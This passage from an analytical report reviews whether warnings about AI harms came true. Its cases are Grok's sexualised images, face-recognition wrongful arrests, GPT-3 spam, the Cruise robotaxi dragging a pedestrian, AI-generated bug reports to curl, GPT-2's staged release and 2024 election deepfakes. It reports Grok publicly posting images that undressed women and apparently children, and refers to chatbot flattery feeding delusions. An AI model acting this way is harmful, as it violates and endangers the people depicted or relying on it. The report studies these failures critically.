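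By then, reporters had shown that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would sometimes answer requests on the social network X to undress women in photographs. Since this kind of harm was already known, the coalition can claim only to have predicted its scale and identified the missing restriction that would allow it to spread that widely.

Four months later, in late December 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs with requests that Grok put them in bikinis or take off their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. These figures are approximate because the group extrapolated them from a sample of 20,000 images, but the warning would have been correct even if the true total were a tenth as large.

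Causation is easier to establish here than with delusions, because the image is itself the violation and anyone could see which program had made it. Some of these users might otherwise have used one of the many "nudify" apps, but Grok still caused more harm than a version that refused to undress strangers would have. Such a version was plainly possible, since X introduced that restriction in mid-January, after first limiting the feature to paying subscribers. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation.

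xAI's fault here was worse than a failure of foresight, because the coalition's warning was public and xAI had already marketed sexual content as a feature. The company would probably have learned little from a hazard analysis.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

In October 2016 researchers at Georgetown University's law school published a report on American police forces' use of face recognition. They requested records from more than a hundred agencies and drew on a 2012 study, co-written by an FBI scientist, which found that several algorithms were less accurate on Black faces. A search compares a suspect's picture with a database and returns a ranked list of similar faces. The report explained that if lower accuracy causes the software to miss the right person, innocent people move up the list, and the police may investigate them.

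Other researchers then measured the errors more thoroughly. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so these results were only indirect evidence about arrests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published direct evidence in December 2019. It tested 189 algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Black or Asian faces than two white faces, though some of the most accurate showed little difference in database searches.

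Small error rates matter because databases are large. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search through 10 million photographs will turn up about ten strangers.

The first known wrongful arrest came in February 2019, 28 months after the Georgetown report, when police in New Jersey jailed Nijeer Parks for ten days. His case did not become public until late 2020. The public first heard about the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his family in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. Software had matched a blurry picture from a shop's camera to his old driving licence. Detectives then put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him even though she had seen the theft only on video. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

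Police documents and court records show each step and establish that the false match contributed to the arrest. Showing that the racial difference in accuracy also contributed is harder. Nearly all the people known to have been arrested after a false match are Black, but nearly four in five Detroit residents are Black too, so an algorithm that was equally accurate for every racial group would also have produced mostly Black victims there. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how many searches the police ran for each group and how many led to the wrong person, and few forces publish these figures.

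Of the four warnings, this one led to the most action. A follow-up to the 2018 study found that Microsoft had cut its program's error rate for darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.5% in about a year. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and several companies stopped selling it to police in 2020. Yet in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Again, a witness had picked her photograph after a face recognition match.

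The companies had improved the number that researchers published. But the arrests also depended on detectives who treated a lead as an identification, and on line-ups that were almost certain to confirm it because the software had picked someone who looked like the suspect. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, nearly eight years after the Georgetown report, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based only on a face recognition match or on a line-up held directly after one. This rule addresses the steps that led from a match to an arrest.

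### Which warnings were good, and why few people acted

| Harm | Basis of the warning | What it got right | What it left out | Delay | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | One psychiatrist's judgement | The kind of person and the effect | How many cases, and when | 21 months | Association |
| Emotional reliance | A company's observation of its testers | Attachment to a general assistant | Flattery and users in crisis | 8 months | Allegation |
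| Sexual images | Campaigners' examination of a product | The product, the missing restriction and the scale | The date | 4 months | Demonstrated |
| Wrongful arrests | Police records and measured error rates | The group and the false match | Misleading line-ups | 28 months | Demonstrated for the match, not for the racial difference |

No warning in the table came from STPA, an impact assessment or a trait-cause-effect graph. Most of these methods are rarely applied to such products, and companies seldom publish the results, so their absence doesn't show that they are worse. The table does suggest that studying the actual system helps. The campaigners and the Georgetown researchers looked at a particular tool used by particular people, and they described more of the pathway to harm than Østergaard could from a few sessions with ChatGPT. His advantage was that he knew what delusions look like,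 which the engineers who trained the model presumably did not.

The warning that came true soonest after it was made also required the least foresight. By August 2025 the tool existed, people wanted to misuse it, and only one restriction was preventing them. Earlier warnings have to predict further ahead and are usually vaguer, which makes them easier to dismiss.

The vagueness of the predictions was only part of the reason people failed to act on them. Østergaard wrote for psychiatrists, who could question their patients but could not retrain a chatbot. People at OpenAI and xAI could have changed the products, but they had evidence that users liked them. Police chiefs had little reason to look for wrongful arrests, because only the people arrested suffered from them until the lawsuits began.

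The companies can reasonably argue that they receive a great many warnings, and that a developer that stopped for every risk in the MIT repository would never release anything. This argument is weaker when the precaution is inexpensive. A test for flattery would have cost OpenAI very little compared with training the model, and the company added one after the update failed.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some groups also read an ending, and each of these groups read a different one. When asked how likely each outcome had been, people gave the ending they had read a higher probability than people who had read no ending gave it. In a related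 study, people estimated the chances of various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher estimates than they actually had for the things that happened.

Requiring a dated text rules out claims to have foreseen the Grok episode that rest only on a remembered conversation from 2024. The rule does much less to stop people from reading later events into an old text. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, observed that even a short exposure to it could induce delusional thinking in quite normal people. He meant that they mistakenly believed a simple program understood them, not that they were ill, but today his remark looks like a prediction of chatbot psychosis.

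Choosing the first case leaves room for bias as well. Someone who admires Østergaard's editorial could exclude Chail because he used a companion app, while a critic could count him because a psychotic man who believed his chatbot was an angel fits the editorial's description, and both would be following the rule.

The rule also can't correct for how these four cases were found. Each became a candidate because the harm occurred and somebody then searched for an early warning. Suppose that in 2023 two hundred commentators each warned of a different harm, and that 5% of the warnings came true by luck. Ten commentators would now appear to have predicted harms skillfully, because a search that starts from harms that occurred would miss the other 190 warnings.

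*Chatbots and delusions*, a later editorial, acknowledges that the concern of August 2023 was only speculation at the time. Researchers could test such speculation more fairly by collecting every warning about chatbots that psychiatric journals published in 2023, having coders write down what would count as each warning coming true before they look at any later evidence, and only then searching the clinical records. The coders would still have read the news, but they would have to score the forgotten warnings too.

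## Harms that were missed and predictions that failed

A fair score must also count harms that nobody took seriously beforehand. In the first three cases below, somebody had named a harm close to the one that occurred, but gave it little weight or expected it to happen differently. In the last two, people predicted serious harm that has not clearly occurred.

### Spam instead of propaganda

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 through its own servers, which let it monitor how they used the model. It had studied influence operations (organised covert campaigns to sway public opinion) and aimed its first rules and detection tools at the risks it expected. These included misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model that writes code.

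OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of this misuse, and had anticipated the rest but not expected it to be so common. It had foreseen spam, for example, which it listed in 2019 among the possible misuses of GPT-2, an earlier model. An evaluator who checked only the kind of harm would count spam as a correct prediction, even though OpenAI had underestimated how common it would be. Environmental assessors also make most of their errors about the quantity of harm rather than the kind.

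This error affected the company's safeguards. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long articles. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. OpenAI was also slow to act on some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

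OpenAI did not break down the hundreds of actors by type, so outsiders cannot calculate what share were spammers. Skilled propagandists may also be harder to catch than people selling pills. But tools designed to find political content should have made influence operations look more common than they were, so the contrast OpenAI describes is probably real.

When considering foreseeable misuse, a team doing an impact assessment could have given spam more weight if it had asked who already pays for large amounts of cheap text. Sellers of dubious medicines had been sending junk email for decades. But this reasoning benefits from hindsight. The same question would also have suggested fake reviews and school essays, and the team would still have had to guess which would be most common.

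### A robotaxi that moved after a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet.

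Cruise (2024) released two investigations, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The taxi's software was designed to choose between an emergency stop and pulling over, depending partly on what the car had hit and on which side. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. A side impact called for a milder response, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept it from stopping there.

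The car never recognised that someone was underneath. It stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

Regulators and developers had already considered the general question of what a car should do after a crash. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance from the US vehicle safety regulator, treats post-crash behaviour as a separate safety element and advises developers to consider both cutting the power that moves the car and moving it off the road, depending on the severity of the crash. GM wrote in a safety report on its Cruise vehicle that the car would typically brake to a stop after an impact. GM had analysed the car's risks with fault trees, failure mode analysis and HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which examines how each function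 of a system could deviate from its intended purpose. Cruise's software could also keep the car stopped, so its designers must have recognised that moving could sometimes be dangerous.

The public record does not show whether Cruise considered that the car might misjudge a person's position and drive on with the person underneath. Both investigators treated Cruise's safety processes as outside their scope. Exponent reviewed the company's justification for its choice of pull-over areas, but the released version of its report blacks out the details. Cruise may therefore have foreseen the hazard that it failed to control.

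Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, quotes Cruise staff who thought it impractical to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and who called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". In Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 driving systems. If each had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have covered:

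950 × 100 × 365 ≈ 35 million miles a year

At that rate, the company could expect such a collision between once every three years and three or four times a year. Staff could reasonably call the event rare, but its rarity did not justify leaving it out of the analysis.

Public officials had been more worried about the opposite hazard, cars that stopped and stayed where they were. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) complained about Cruise cars that stopped in traffic lanes and had to be retrieved by staff. In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that braked too hard or became immobilised. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to let them move without waiting for help. The criticism can explain only part of the design, because the recall covers software dating back to October 2021, before the city's first comments and the federal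 investigation, but it may have discouraged Cruise from changing the software to make its cars wait.

With hindsight, the third step of STPA seems the natural place to find the hazard, because "the car pulls over after a collision while a person is underneath" is a typical unsafe control action. In the fourth step, the analyst would ask why the car might wrongly register the way as clear. Failure mode analysis was less likely to find the hazard, because nothing had broken. But GM used HAZOP, which also lets an analyst ask what happens if the car pulls over when it shouldn't, so a different method might not have helped. An STPA analyst might also have accepted the pull-over, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

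Koopman proposes that the car wait briefly for remote staff before moving at all. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

The people involved also responded badly. The remote staff had seen and heard the collision, but Cruise first classified it as minor. Koopman found no sign that the company or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, staff tried to show federal and state regulators the full video that day over a poor connection, but never mentioned the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later. An analyst who limited the system boundary to the car would have missed these failures.

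Seventeen months after the Cruise collision, AVSC (2025), an industry group for driverless vehicles, published a best practice on behaviour immediately after a crash. It might have helped Cruise's engineers if it had existed earlier, but it is little evidence of foresight, because by then everyone in the industry knew about the case.

### More bug reports than volunteers can read

Billions of devices use curl, a free program for transferring data. A small team checks reports of security flaws in it, and from 2019 the project paid rewards for genuine reports. Language models then let people write a convincing report without having found a flaw.

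In July 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week and that only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine. Each took three or four people at least half an hour. Twenty reports would therefore contain one real flaw, and the other 19 would cost the team at least:

19 × 3.5 people × 0.5 hours ≈ 33 hours

AI caused only part of this burden. Stenberg classed about a fifth of the reports as AI "slop", and people had sent in bad reports long before language models. But he told the Swedish news site etn.se that both kinds of bad report were increasing (*cURL removes bug bounties*).

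LWN, a news site about free software, describes what Stenberg tried first. He added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the rewards gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

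AI has also helped curl. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to the interview quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. It is therefore unclear whether language models have left curl worse off overall, though the project would clearly be better off if people checked a model's output before sending it.

The closest early warning came in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by researchers from several institutions, including OpenAI. They described attackers who use bots to flood information channels with noise. They anticipated the mechanism but not the motive, because the people writing to curl wanted a reward and some probably believed what the model had told them. Neither Weidinger and colleagues' 21 risks nor the MIT repository's 24 subdomains include a category for overwhelmed reviewers. The repository's nearest subdomain, pollution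 of the information ecosystem, concerns the loss of a shared sense of reality. One of the repository's 1,725 individual risks may come closer.

Similar harm had already occurred elsewhere. In December 2022 the programmers' forum Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT because its volunteers could not check the thousands that were arriving. Two months later, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to new stories for much the same reason. A maintainer who had followed those cases could have predicted the problem that Stenberg first complained about publicly in January 2024.

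People using a grid of stakeholders and failures like the one in AHA!, which already had a column for repeated false alarms, might have found the harm earlier if they had added a row for the person who has to check the output. This is also a judgment made in hindsight, and it may overestimate the grid, because AHA!'s answers did not change significantly when errors were repeated. People might have written that a volunteer wastes an hour without foreseeing that a project would have to stop paying for real discoveries.

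A language model developer using STPA would probably have drawn the system boundary too narrowly to include curl. Curl's own team could have done better by asking, in STPA's fourth step, what would delay its response to a genuine report.

### Why a predicted harm may not appear

When a predicted harm does not appear, the prediction may have been wrong, but there are other possible explanations. The table lists the evidence that would support each one.

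| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The harm was prevented. | It occurs in similar places where nobody took the precaution. |
| The harm was delayed. | It appears later, in the way people predicted, once the technology is better or cheaper. |
| The harm was unmeasured. | A more thorough search finds cases from the original period. |
| The harm was never likely. | People had the means and a motive, but a thorough search finds that few of them acted. |

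The explanations can be true at the same time. A precaution may prevent some cases and delay others, while the rest go unreported. The people who made the prediction have an obvious reason to prefer one of the first three explanations.

### GPT-2 and the misuse OpenAI feared

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs. OpenAI released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

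OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model is a poor explanation for this. In August 2019 two graduate students published their own copy, so for the last three months of the delay OpenAI was withholding something anyone could download. The delay may have prevented some misuse before then, and it gave researchers time to study how to detect the model's text.

Some misuse of GPT-2 probably went unmeasured, because OpenAI could not see what people wrote with the model once they could run it on their own computers. In October 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, submitted 1,001 comments written with GPT-2 to an American government consultation on health insurance in Idaho, more than half of the 1,810 comments received. Weiss then told officials which ones to ignore, but someone with worse intentions could have kept quiet. He also found that readers could not reliably distinguish such comments from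 human ones.

There is also good evidence that the predicted misuse was delayed. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, which were by then far better than GPT-2. None of the operations seemed to have gained a large audience by using them. GPT-2 itself was probably never likely to be used for large-scale propaganda, because its longer texts tended to become incoherent and human writers were cheap.

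OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the company's decision to delay GPT-2 as an example of outsized caution. OpenAI now prefers to release systems step by step and learn from how people use them. The spam that it discovered only after releasing GPT-3 supports this approach. But OpenAI earns money from releasing models, so it has a commercial reason to see its earlier caution as excessive. The feared misuse was at least possible with GPT-2, and the nine-month delay was a precaution with little downside.

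### Deepfakes and elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which surveys experts about global risks every year, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk over the next two years. It cited AI and the many elections due in that period. Many journalists expected deepfakes to disrupt that year's elections.

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. This bore out the prediction that people would use deepfakes against voters, but the prediction that deepfakes would seriously disrupt elections is much harder to support.

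In December 2024 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a review of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide, drawn from a collection by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intention to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI-generated newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that similar material would have been cheap to produce without AI, since an actor can imitate a politician's voice and a misleading caption on a real photograph costs nothing. They argued that misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on the tools used to make it.

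This is good evidence against the strongest predictions for 2024, but the 78 cases were only those that *WIRED* had found, and they could easily exclude fakes that circulated in private messages. Comparing costs one item at a time is also a poor way to judge campaigns that need thousands of different versions, for which AI would save much more money.

Prevention may partly explain why deepfakes had little effect on the 2024 elections. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law already banned unsolicited calls with AI-generated voices, and about 20 technology companies promised to act against deceptive election content. To show that these measures worked, a researcher would have to find more of this deception where the measures did not apply. Without that comparison, the better explanation is that deepfakes were never likely to change much in 2024, because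 people who wanted to mislead voters already had cheap ways to do it.

Evaluators could use the US midterm elections of November 2026 to test whether the harm predicted for 2024 was only delayed. They would need to compare similar voters who had and had not seen a deceptive item, looking at what they believed and whether they voted. Counting AI-made advertisements would not be enough, because many might be harmless and campaigns could have made others without AI. If deepfakes had a substantial effect in 2026, the people who predicted it for 2024 were right about how the harm would occur but expected it too early. If campaigns only used more deepfakes, the prediction would still lack support.

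### What analysts tend to overlook

The table compares the three missed or underrated harms on four features that might have made them easy to overlook.

| Case | Ordinary commercial abuse | Victims who were not users | Harm after a first failure | Harm from volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of GPT-3 | Yes, the spam | Yes, people who received it | No | Yes |
| Cruise robotaxi | No | Yes | Yes | No |
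| Reports to curl | Yes, for the rewards | Yes | No | Yes |

Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they were chosen because the misses were already known. The warnings that came true provide a rough check. Harm to non-users appears in every row, but such harm isn't always missed. Grok's sexual images and the wrongful arrests also hurt people who had not used the system, and others had warned about both. A harm may be easier to foresee if it has a name, such as sexual abuse or false arrest, and organisations that campaign against it, whereas nobody campaigned for volunteers who read bug reports.

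Commercial abuse may be easy to underrate because it is familiar. The feared influence operations involved hostile governments or political extremists, who are more memorable than someone selling pills. Volume is also hard to notice when people judge a model one output at a time. A false bug report looks like a minor nuisance unless the analyst estimates how many people can now write one and compares the time needed to read all the reports with the time available.

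The earlier cases best support the pattern in which harm follows a first failure. The Georgetown researchers foresaw false matches in face recognition but left out the misleading line-ups that followed. Cruise's designers prepared for collisions, but their software misjudged one and made the injuries worse. Analysts have a practical reason to stop at the first failure. The companion app has 48 possible unsafe control actions, so checking every case in which one follows a different one would mean examining 48 × 47 = 2,256 sequences.
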